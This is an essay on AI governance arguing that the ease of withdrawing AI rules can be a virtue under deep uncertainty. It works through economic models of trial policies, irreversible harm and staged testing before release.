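# Reversibility as a virtue of AI regulation under deep uncertainty

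## The objection that policy can be undone, and the reply

AI governance is work on the laws, standards and institutions under which companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety researchers test AI systems, look inside them and try to train them to behave reliably. Both fields aim to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, and they rely on mostly the same donors and often the same people. Anyone choosing between them will eventually hear the objection that policy work is worth less because a new government can revoke a rule but not a research result.

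A rule is reversible to the extent that a government can withdraw or change it easily and quickly. Reversibility is a defect according to the argument from permanence, but some scholars of regulation consider it a virtue, at least in rules for a technology that nobody yet understands well, because keeping a mistaken rule may do more harm than losing a good one.

### The objection

Suppose two groups start work in the same year. One successfully campaigns for a rule requiring AI developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release. The other publishes a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Then the government changes, and the incoming president revokes the testing rule with a signature, ending its benefit. Other researchers can still use and improve the detection method whoever holds office, so its benefits accumulate.

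A safety rule does most of its good when a developer is about to build or release a dangerous system, and nobody knows when that will be. A rule that lapsed a year earlier offers no protection at that point. To keep a rule in force until then, its supporters have to win every time the question of keeping it comes up, because a single loss ends it.

Recent AI policy offers plenty of support for this view. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, illustrates how far political interest can swing with a single series of summits, which Britain opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit and which had become the AI Action Summit in Paris by early 2025. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the American administration changed in 2025, refers to "the fleeting victories of 2023". In Leicht's account, politicians had come to associate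 AI safety with Democrats closely enough for Republicans to retaliate against it, but not closely enough for Democrats to advance it when they won. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* uses the phrase "a house built on sand" for legal machinery that needs a friendly government.

Neither essay argues for giving up on policy. The Asterisk essay proposes putting protections into statute, which a new president is less likely to undo than an agency's programme. Leicht says that outside extraordinarily politicised areas, opponents struggle to roll back as much as supporters can pass. In the research behind Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff found that many laws survive for decades. The objection is therefore strongest for executive orders and for causes that voters and politicians associate with one party.

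### The reply

People who defend revisable rules can accept every fact in the objection and still dispute what follows. Their argument has four premises.

1. Early rules for a poorly understood technology are likely to contain mistakes.
2. Experience, both with the technology and with the rules, reveals the mistakes.
3. Where a government can easily revoke or amend a rule, it can then correct them.
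4. Where a rule has become entrenched, or an industry has captured it, the mistakes stay in force.

If all four hold, a government that writes AI rules early should want them to be easy to undo, and a donor who rates policy work lower because it can be undone is treating a safety feature as a fault. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser come closest to saying this outright in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). They reject the idea that governments get only one chance to regulate AI, and say that changing the rules after learning more is a "crucial feature" of regulation in any field that keeps developing.

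The reasoning goes back to David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology who in 1980 described what later writers call the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that much of his answer was to prefer correctable decisions, whose errors show up soon and are cheap to fix. Collingridge had nuclear power and high-rise housing in mind, but the idea extends naturally to statutes, since people may come to regret those too. But an AI system can also be the commitment that is hard to reverse, and in that case Collingridge's advice favours restraining the technology.

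One reason to expect early rules to go wrong is deep uncertainty, which analysts define as a situation where experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes of a choice, on their probabilities or on how to value them. Lempert, who develops methods for deciding under such conditions, includes disagreement about how actions lead to consequences. Insurers pricing car accidents, by contrast, have long records of what goes wrong and how often. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that AI regulators have borrowed the insurers' sort of risk management, although it cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Specialists also admit that they are unsure what to do. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, would have no strong answer if the US government asked for the ideal AI policy, not even on whether the rules should apply to models, whole systems or the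 laboratories that make them.

Some of the likely mistakes are already visible. California's bill SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act based developers' duties on the amount of computation used to train a model, in order to cover only the very largest models. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, expect far more models to exceed such thresholds than the drafters intended, and doubt that computing power tracks danger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an older American example, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law about home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

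Mistakes have to be noticed before anyone can fix them. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) uses the European Union's AI Act to describe how developers, companies and auditors must work out in practice what abstract legal requirements mean for a given system; settling the meaning too early would cut that learning short. Some harms may appear only once people use the technology, a possibility that Gans (2024) includes in an economic model. But the premise that mistakes will be noticed is weaker than it looks. In *AI policy in the US government*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns would-be officials that it can be hard to know whether a policy they helped to enact did any good. If nobody can tell, a government may keep a bad rule for years even if the rule is not entrenched.

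The third premise concerns option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. A family that rents a house in an unfamiliar town may pay more each month than it would on a mortgage, in return for the freedom to leave. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest treating AI regulation as an investment that carries options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, provided that regulators monitor how the rules are working and are willing to reopen them. Without that monitoring, the options are worth little. Governments can keep their options open and still act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the full consequences of AI "fundamentally uncertain" but concludes that governments must often make policy before the uncertainty clears. If a legislature can withdraw a rule, it can act at that stage without committing itself permanently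 to its first guess.

Entrenchment is anything, legal or political, that makes a rule harder to change than it was to adopt. A constitution may require a larger majority for repeal than for passage, but most entrenchment is less formal. Dickinson and Frazier describe how a new statute changes expectations and business models, and how the compliance work it creates gives some people an interest in preserving that work. Inertia then keeps even a badly designed law in place.

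Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Capture makes rules harder to undo, because an industry that profits from a rule has both the motive and the money to defend it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that since the printing press, fear of new technology has led to legislation that protects established firms. People who fear AI most also worry about capture. In the discussion beneath Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, feared that capture would lead to a pause in AI development that exempted the big companies that most needed to pause. Richard Ngo complained in the same discussion that supporters of regulation had written almost nothing about how capture might increase the danger. Kokotajlo still favoured targeted rules because he thought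 that having no regulation of human-level AI would be worse.

That is a fair argument for trying, but it doesn't settle how hard the resulting policy should be to undo. If policy is easy to undo, then so are mistakes in policy, and the misfortune described in the fourth premise is rare. The harder policy is to undo, the weaker the objection becomes and the more harm a mistaken rule can do. 80,000 Hours stresses this second possibility when it tells readers that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report. Both complaints can be true only if they concern different rules. An executive order may be revoked in a day, while a statute with an industry built around it may remain after every reason for it is gone, and the worst case would be if the good rules were the ones that are easy to undo.

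### The rule, its effects and the harm

Part of the dispute comes from using "reversible" for three different things.

One thing a government can reverse is the rule itself. In an executive order on AI, President Biden told companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term, as Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* recounts, without having to persuade Congress.

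A rule's effects can last after it is repealed. The Biden administration had also created an AI Safety Institute, and before the revocation Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* carried a warning that the institute's power and reach were in danger along with the order. Yet the institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), it has since announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. *Executive Action that Lasts* argues that a president who moves first gains power over successors too, contrary to most observers' assumption that they can easily reverse a predecessor's unilateral acts. This persistence eases the concern behind the objection, because even a short-lived policy may leave something useful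 behind. But it also weakens the reply, because repealing a bad rule, however easy, does not always repair the harm. If the rule has driven small developers out of business, repeal will not bring them back.

Some of the harms that AI rules exist to prevent can be repaired. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, for example, the bank can reconsider and pay compensation. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are concerned with outcomes that cannot be repaired, including human extinction and authoritarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can remove any longer. Even a brief gap in the rules may then do permanent harm, because passing a lapsed rule again does not undo what happened in the meantime. Gibson and Tang want regulators to err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential, and to stay flexible because the evidence will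 change.

So it may be possible to reverse an order on AI but not the agency that grew up alongside it, and reversing a policy would not undo a catastrophe. The option value in the reply comes only from being able to reverse the rule itself. That value shrinks when a bad rule does lasting damage, and it can become negative when a good rule lapses just before an irreparable harm.

### What each side takes for granted

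People who object that policy can be undone assume that the rules at risk are good ones. Campaigners naturally think well of the rules they won, but a donor comparing policy with research has to allow for rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, and early repeal is the best available outcome for those.

The reply also has a hidden premise, that repeal tracks evidence. This would make it selective repeal, which removes bad rules at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose a country has ten AI rules, six helpful and four harmful, and a new government revokes five of them. If it chooses at random, it will on average leave three helpful rules and two harmful ones, the same proportions as before. Provided the original ten did more good than harm overall, the country is worse off, and the objection stands. If the government chooses by the evidence, it can remove all four harmful rules and lose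 only one helpful one. If it follows whoever lobbies hardest, it may revoke five helpful rules and keep every harmful one. The rules are equally reversible in all three cases, so the difference in outcome comes from how the government chooses which ones to repeal.

The power to reverse a policy is only as useful as the judgement of those who hold it, and there are reasons to doubt that evidence usually guides them. When a president revokes a policy on the first day in office, the timing depends at least partly on the electoral calendar. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who put their faith in learning, concede in The Regulatory Review that AI rules shift with political priorities and power, and that institutions tend to let rules persist even when new evidence tells against them. A sunset clause forces a decision by making a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. But according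 to JOLT Digest, a temporary law can still become permanent if the review leaves out critical information or the political mood changes. Bullock (2026), who favours building up the state's capacity to regulate, admits that no one can promise that governments will never abuse new powers.

Both assumptions can be tested by looking at how long laws survive, what legislatures do when a rule is due to expire, which mistakes have lasted and who defended them, and what governments have done with their AI rules since 2023.

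## Models of a rule that can be withdrawn

Several legal scholars have used models from economics to work out the value of being able to withdraw a rule. The payoffs are invented, so the models are no guide to the value of any actual law. But they make the conditions behind the argument explicit, so anyone can change one and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Trying the worse-looking policy first

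Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that uncertainty about a policy's results is an advantage when lawmakers can reverse the policy. They can drop a failure after a year or two and keep a success indefinitely, so they gain more from a good surprise than they lose from a bad one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares average benefits and ignores how widely the results might vary. Followers of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who distrusted sweeping reform, and supporters of the precautionary principle both see wide variation as a reason for caution. Listokin thinks this is bad advice for policies that are easy to undo.

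In the article's main example, an existing policy produces benefits worth 50 a year. A new policy costs 20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of producing 120 a year; otherwise it produces nothing. The new policy looks worse, since it costs more and its average benefit is only 24 a year. The discount rate is 10%, so 110 in a year's time is worth 100 today.

At that rate, 50 a year for ever is worth 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 today. If the government tries the new policy for a year instead, there are two possibilities:

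- The new policy succeeds, with probability 0.2. The government keeps it, and 120 a year for ever is worth 1,200.
- The new policy fails, with probability 0.8. The government returns to the old policy, which is worth 500 ÷ 1.1, or about 454.5, because its benefits start a year late.

After subtracting the cost of introduction, the trial is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 1,200) + (0.8 × 454.5) ≈ 584.

So the government should try the new policy first, even though it will probably fail. Listokin prints 585.82 because the article's calculation discounts the old policy's first year but not the first year of a successful new policy. Some of the later examples contain similar slips, but these don't change which policy is better.

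The same numbers could apply to a reporting rule for AI companies. Suppose companies now report dangerous failures of their systems to the government voluntarily, and these reports prevent harm worth 50 a year. A compulsory scheme would cost 20 to set up. It would have a one-in-five chance of bringing in the failures that companies now keep quiet about, raising the benefit to 120. More probably, the companies' lawyers would submit defensive paperwork of no use to officials, and the candid voluntary reports would stop. A government that could judge the scheme after a year and abolish it cheaply should still try it.

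Nobody knows the chance that such a scheme would work, but the government does not need an exact figure, because with these payoffs the trial beats the old policy whenever that chance is above about 9%. Listokin notes that lawmakers who cannot estimate the odds can assume the worst and still favour the risky policy, as long as its bad effects are reversible. The payoffs are harder to agree on, because people who dispute what an AI reporting scheme is for will not accept the same estimate of what a successful one is worth.

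The trial remains worthwhile under some other changes to the example. Introducing the new policy could cost up to 104, about two years of the old policy's benefits, and the trial would still be worthwhile. Lowering the discount rate to 5% gives later years more weight and raises the trial's advantage from 84 to 222. The advantage also grows if the trial teaches lawmakers about other policies they might try. A reporting rule, for example, could be valuable even if it did little good directly, because the reports might show which further rules were needed.

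A trial in one place can also help people elsewhere. Listokin lowers the chance of success to 8%, which is too low for a state to gain from a trial on its own. He then adds a second state of equal size that keeps the old policy for a year and copies the new one if it works. The state that runs the trial can expect about 494 and the state that watches about 551. Their average, 523, is more than the 500 that each would get if neither tried. But each state would rather watch than go first, so Listokin suggests subsidies for states that experiment, and wants very few national laws that override state ones.

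The example is much more sensitive to how long a policy must run before anyone can judge it. The trial is worth 584 if the government can judge the new policy after one year, 551 after two and 521 after three. If judging it takes four years, the trial is worth only 493 (Listokin prints 495.06), less than the 500 from keeping the old policy, because in four cases out of five the country goes without the old policy's benefits for all four years. An AI reporting scheme could easily need four years if officials spend the first writing forms and hiring staff, and serious failures are rare. By then the AI systems it was designed for would be several generations old.

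### When the new policy is hard to undo

Listokin then raises the new policy's chance of success to 60%, which brings its average benefit to 72 a year, compared with 50 for the old policy. This time everyone will find out next year whether the new policy works, even if nobody has adopted it. Whether the government should adopt it now or wait depends on how soon it can reverse its choice.

| When the government can undo its choice | Adopt the new policy now | Keep the old policy for now |
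|---|---|---|
| It can never undo the new policy, but can drop the old one after a year | 700 | 871 |
| It can undo either policy after one year | 882 | 871 |
| It can undo either policy after four years | 837 | 779 |

If an irreversible policy fails, the country is left with nothing permanently. Waiting gives up some benefit for a year but is certain to avoid that outcome, so it is by far the better choice. In the third row, keeping the old policy also commits the government, so waiting for better information means four years of a second-best policy. That loss outweighs the value of the information, and the government does best to ignore the variation in results and pick the policy with the higher average. Listokin's own figures for waiting in these two cases, 874 and 775, differ from those in the table because the article does not discount some delayed costs and benefits.

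The middle row is not in the article but follows from the same numbers, and it comes closest to the case for early AI rules that are easy to withdraw. Being able to repeal the policy after a year raises the value of adopting it immediately from 700 to 882. This is slightly better than waiting, even though waiting would reveal for free whether the policy works.

Governments that wait to regulate may learn very little. *Regulation of Emerging Risk* (Wansley, 2016) challenges the conventional advice that agencies should postpone regulating a risky new technology until they can confidently predict its effects. It proposes that agencies use temporary bans to protect the public while they coordinate experiments to find out which rules work, and it applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. This delays the technology instead of the rule, which is a sensible precaution where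 the harm might be irreversible.

Listokin also ranks kinds of law by how hard they are to change. Amending the US Constitution takes supermajorities, so it is a poor place for risky policies. A statute has to pass both houses of Congress and get past the president. Agencies can change their regulations more easily, after giving notice and considering public comments, and appeal courts can reverse themselves more easily still if they do not feel tightly bound by precedent. The riskier a policy is, the easier the law containing it should be to change. By this reasoning, the Asterisk essay's advice to put AI protections into statute is better suited to rules that have already worked than to first attempts.

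A sunset clause can make a statute more suitable for experiments. A single law could list several policies to try in turn, each for a set period, with the next taking effect unless legislators vote to keep the current one. Listokin adds that the last policy could be deliberately unpleasant, to make legislators decide.

### Pricing the option into rulemaking

*Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline* (Molk and Rowell, 2016) compares a revocable rule to a share held with a put option, which is the right to sell the share at a fixed price. The owner can keep the share if it rises, or limit the loss by selling at the fixed price if it collapses.

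Their example is a choice between one policy that is certain to produce $300 million in benefits and another with even odds of producing $500 million or nothing. The second is worth only $250 million on average if the regulator must stick with it. But suppose the regulator can switch to the first policy when the second fails, at a cost of *q* million dollars. Half the time the country gets 500, and half the time it gets 300 − *q*, for an average of 400 − *q*/2. The riskier policy is the better choice if switching costs less than $200 million. The option to switch is worth the difference between 400 − *q*/2 and 250, or 150 − *q*/2.

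American agencies have to weigh costs and benefits before they issue major rules, but Molk and Rowell say that agencies have no settled practice of counting this option. They suggest four ways to do so, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- Follow rules of thumb, above all to avoid policies that would be very costly to change.
- Rank the candidate policies by average benefit, by how much the benefit might vary and by how easy each would be to replace, and then weigh the three rankings against one another.
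- Draw a decision tree that includes later chances to switch.
- Calculate a price for the option, as financial traders do.

The last two methods need a list of possible futures with a probability and a payoff for each. No such list exists under deep uncertainty, so an AI regulator can probably use only the first two. Even these would go further than a draft of the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, the draft suggested valuing a regulation as an option mainly where irreversibility matters, as with endangered species, or where the timing of economic developments is central, so an ordinary AI reporting rule might not qualify.

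Companies may object that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. Molk and Rowell count the loss of investment from this uncertainty as a drawback of flexibility, and accept that it may sometimes outweigh the benefits. In some cases they would even let a regulator bind its successors, for instance to protect a policy whose costs come early and whose benefits come late. Many safety rules fit that description, because companies start paying to comply at once, while the accident that would justify the expense may be years away. But Molk and Rowell acknowledge that regulators can also bind their successors to policies that serve the regulators' own agenda, or that they wrongly believe to be good.

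In *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, Spitzer and Talley (2014) model a regulator whose decisions a court can review. The regulator can learn about a proposed rule by studying it in advance or by adopting it provisionally, with the option of withdrawing it. They find no principled reason to leave the value of that option out of a cost-benefit analysis, although American judges had been sceptical of it. But they also conclude that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too reluctant. If so, regulators are likely to overestimate what a trial would teach them.

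In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, decided to test its limits on the fees that exchanges charge for trades. It planned to assign 1,460 stocks at random to two groups, one with a much lower cap on fees and the other with a ban on the rebates that exchanges pay to brokers. The test would expire after one year unless the commission extended it for a second. The exchanges sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the programme down in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). The commission had taken no position on whether the existing fees were a problem, and the court held that it could not impose costly requirements merely to find out.

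The ruling may still allow some experiments, since the court stressed that the programme was not a trial run of a new regulation. Sherry (2020) reports in *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot* that one of the judges wrote separately that the commission has the power to run experimental pilots but needed to say more about what was wrong and how the rule would help. In 2022 the commission proposed concrete changes to its trading rules without a pilot, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts in a later case. The argument for reversible rules depends on regulators being candid about uncertainty, but that candour can be a legal weakness. An agency that adopted an AI reporting rule just to see whether companies were hiding anything might meet the same objection in an American court, unless Congress had authorised it to collect the information.

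### Evidence, repeal and lasting damage

In Listokin's main example, officials know by the end of the first year whether the new policy works. But a rule can make it harder to tell whether it is still needed. If rangers ban campfires and a summer passes without forest fires, they cannot tell whether the ban worked or the woods were too wet to burn. Warren and Wilkening model a regulator with this problem and find that the regulation lasts much longer than it would if the regulator had full information, even when the need for it is likely to pass. Lifting the regulation as an experiment can help, but only if the experiment is cheap and effective enough.

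One remedy is for an agency to compare people, companies, states or periods with and without a given rule. *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that works on improving agency procedure, calls variation "the key to agency learning". Such comparisons are harder for the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies make it and they differ in many other ways.

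Companies may also behave differently because they know a rule is being tested. Legal Planet's *Regulatory Field Experiments* (2012) warns that firms facing a three-month experiment may wait it out or act "nice" until it ends, whereas a permanent rule might lead them to move somewhere with weaker regulation. A short trial can therefore give misleading results, and a long one may not be worth running.

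Even clear evidence is useless if lawmakers ignore it. Suppose that a failed policy does not vanish after one year but has the same chance of repeal at the end of every year. That chance is its repeal rate, the yearly probability that the government withdraws a rule still in force. If the rate is *r*, and lawmakers never repeal a success, the trial in Listokin's main example is worth

220 + 400*r* ÷ (0.1 + *r*).

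This exceeds 500 only if *r* is above about 23%. With a repeal rate of 10%, the trial is worth just 420.

The calculation is the same whether the delay comes from missing evidence or from unwilling legislators. Suppose officials could recognise that an AI reporting scheme was useless only after a serious accident happened without any warning in the reports. The trial would then be worthwhile only if such accidents happened about once every four years and the legislature abolished the scheme promptly after the first one.

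In this model too, the trial is worthwhile only if lawmakers repeal failures at a higher rate than successes. If they repeal both at the same rate, whatever that rate is, the new policy brings an average of 24 a year instead of 50 while it is in force, and the country never recovers the loss.

Listokin expects elected officials to avoid long shots if voters punish failure, even when the gamble is a good one for the country. Officials may also do an industry a favour and call it an experiment. Listokin replies that lobbyists have less reason to seek favours that a government can quickly withdraw. This supports reversible rules, since it suggests that they discourage regulatory capture as well as making it easier to correct. But it assumes that governments do withdraw such favours, despite the industry's lobbying.

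The main example also assumes that returning to the old policy is free, which Listokin admits is too strong. The conclusion holds without this assumption, because the trial would still be worthwhile if the government had to pay up to 115 to return after a failed year. Lasting damage is a greater threat to the conclusion. Molk and Rowell call the traces an old rule leaves behind "vestigial effects" and point out that they can change which policies are available later. For instance, a government that abolishes an agency along with its rules must rebuild the agency and collect its data again before it can regulate the industry a second time.

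In the AI reporting example, companies that used to report failures candidly might stay guarded after the compulsory scheme was withdrawn. If that permanently cut the value of voluntary reports from 50 a year to less than about 38, the trial would have been a mistake. Listokin distinguishes this kind of damage, which outlasts the policy and reduces the value of experimenting, from catastrophe. A very large loss from which a country recovers lowers a policy's average benefit but does not remove the value of experimenting.

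Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation*, raises a different objection, that people may misuse the lessons of an experiment. A policy experiment produces what Livermore calls deliberative information, about whether the policy serves the public, and political information, about who supports it and how it affects politicians' careers. When a few towns ban single-use plastic bags, other towns can see whether less rubbish reaches the landfill, or whether shops hand out thicker bags instead. They can also see whether councillors who opposed the ban lost their seats. Bag manufacturers can see which of their arguments worked and improve their next campaign.

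Livermore writes about American states that try out different laws, and does not explore how far the argument extends to pilots run by a central government. Livermore concludes that governments should encourage useful experiments and avoid helping those more likely to produce harmful lessons. For water pollution, Livermore favours state experiments above a national minimum standard, which limits the harm interest groups can do in any one state.

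AI companies could learn from a reporting rule in the same way. The first state to adopt one would show them which objections persuade legislators, and they could use those objections against the rule even if it was working well. In Listokin's example, the trial is worth less than the old policy once a successful policy faces a yearly chance of repeal above about 15%, even if lawmakers withdraw every failure after one year.

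## Models in which the harm cannot be undone, and the policies drawn from them

Listokin's trials are worthwhile because a country can usually drop a failed policy and carry on as before. When a failure does permanent damage, waiting may be better. Opponents of new AI laws use this result to argue that legislators should wait, and supporters of a pause in AI development use it to argue that companies should wait.

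### Why irreversible damage gives waiting a value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to take a step they cannot reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it applies even to people who do not mind risk.

Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir. Over the next decade the reservoir would be worth 10 more than the valley. After that, there are even odds that it will be worth 40 more or, if the valley turns out to hold something precious, 30 less. The average later gain is 5, so a government that considered only averages would build at once, for an expected total of 15. But a government that waits a decade and builds only if the reservoir proves more valuable than the valley can expect half of 40, which is 20. Waiting is better, even though the reservoir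 is worth more on average in both periods. If engineers could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, the government should build immediately and expect 30.

The example assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone builds, and that only building is irreversible. Both assumptions are disputed for AI. People may discover some harms only by using the technology, and a restriction on AI may be as hard to lift as the technology is to recall. The irreversibility effect is therefore a reason for caution about both AI and AI laws, but it does not by itself show where caution matters more.

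### If society learns by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

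In this economy, society learns about the risk simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few industries use the technology. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm, and to speed up once a disaster seems unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the potential damage grows along with its abilities, and because a short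 delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

These long delays depend partly on where the example starts. The two technologies are equally good in the first year, so an industry gives up almost nothing by waiting at first. With the slower growth rate, the condition for adoption implies that even the safest industry should wait about 18 years. If the new technology were already much better, the first industries should switch sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman call for caution about their conclusions and note that early use might help people learn about the dangers, a possibility their model rules out.

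In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this with a tax that differs between industries, or improve matters by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous industries. Either measure has to change as evidence comes in. The ideal tax eventually falls to zero if society learns about the danger faster than the technology grows, as it does in the illustration. So even under this argument for restraint, a government needs rules that it will later relax.

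### If society learns by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether waiting is enough to reveal the dangers of AI. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, but a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour only after millions have used it. If such harms emerge only in use, no one can learn about them by delaying adoption.

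Gans's model has two periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *μ* AI is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. A government chooses what fraction of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that fraction. A benefit in the second period counts for only *δ* times as much as the same benefit in the first.

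Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and *δ* be 0.9, and suppose first that adoption is reversible. If everyone adopts AI immediately, the first period is worth 1 − 4*μ* on average. The government then knows the truth, and keeps AI only if it is harmless, so the total is

1 − 4*μ* + 0.9(1 − *μ*) = 1.9 − 4.9*μ*.

This is positive when the chance of harm is below about 39%. At a 20% chance, full adoption is worth 0.92. At 30%, it loses an average of 0.2 in the first period, but the government learns enough from it to make it worth 0.43 overall.

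If adoption is irreversible, any use of AI that begins in the first period continues in the second. Wider early use makes it likelier that people notice a harm, but leaves less of the economy for the warning to protect. With a 20% chance of harm, adoption by a fraction *x* of the economy is worth

0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*x*²,

which is highest when *x* is about 69%. The value is then 0.43, less than half of what it would be if adoption were reversible. With a 30% chance of harm, even the best level of partial adoption loses money on average, so the government should not adopt AI at all.

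| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | About 69% |
| 30% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

The table is calculated from the payoffs in the January 2024 draft, but two of the draft's printed formulas are inconsistent with those payoffs. The threshold for reversible adoption should be (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*). The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold from 39% to 61%. Its formula for partial adoption would give 94% instead of 69%. Neither error affects Gans's conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Gans repeats this conclusion in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

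With these payoffs, the right policy changes completely between a 20% and a 40% chance of harm, and nobody knows the chance for AI that precisely. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate is about 100 times the 25th. The size of the damage matters just as much. If it were 100 times the benefit instead of four times, even reversible adoption would be justified only when the chance of harm was below about 2%. "Reversible" here means only that people can stop using AI. They still suffer the first period's damage, so the result is little reassurance when the harm needs to happen only once.

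Better laboratory tests would also weaken the case for speed. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% and adoption is reversible. Waiting one period for tests is better than immediate use if the tests would catch a real harm more than about three times in four. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about what researchers can find out before release, which may differ from one harm to another. A laboratory can try to find out whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but it would struggle to predict the model's effect on the job market.

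### Permission is also a policy

In Gans's model, people can reverse the use of AI. The government controls adoption directly and can stop it as soon as it learns of a harm. The model therefore doesn't imply that governments should regulate boldly if they can repeal their rules. Real governments influence adoption through rules, and permitting AI is one of those rules even when no statute mentions it.

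Permitting something can be harder to undo than restricting it. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A government that allows a company to publish a model's weights can revoke the permission the next day, but by then people in other countries may have copies. Revoking permission is just as easy legally when the company offers the model only through its own servers, but it achieves much more because the company can switch the model off.

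Even when an AI system can technically be recalled, businesses and users come to depend on it and resist losing it. An unregulated product can therefore become entrenched, just as critics worry that regulation will.

The order in which a government should act depends on how easily people can stop using the technology and how easily the government can lift a restriction. If people can easily stop using a system but a restriction would be hard to lift, the government has a reason to permit first and restrict later. Because published weights cannot be recalled, they are a reason to restrict first, provided that the government will lift the restriction if the model turns out to be harmless. When both the technology and the restriction are likely to last, option value is a reason to delay either one, and the government has to compare the mistake of permitting a harmful system with the mistake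 of restricting a harmless one.

A government can also try to make adoption more reversible. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper commentary, recommends small experiments that reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. The academic paper adds that governments could fund several designs for AI systems at once, so that there is an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

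### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines what a regulator should do when developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. In the paper's model, a developer can sell its system to everybody at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but it exposes more people to harm.

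Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful activity. If developers and the regulator agreed about the risks, making developers pay for whatever damage their systems caused would be enough. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much too soon. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth. A tax charged in advance would have to depend on how optimistic each developer was, and developers could lower their taxes by pretending to be worried.

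Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system is safe enough for general release or needs a limited trial. After the trial, it either approves the system or orders it withdrawn. They compare this to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

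If the first release were irreversible, the trial would serve no purpose in the model, and the regulator could only permit or forbid each system according to its average expected effects. The two-stage policy requires only the trial to be reversible, because the model ends after the second decision and nobody ever has to recall an approved system. Developers could keep the trial reversible by holding the weights on their own servers until it was over.

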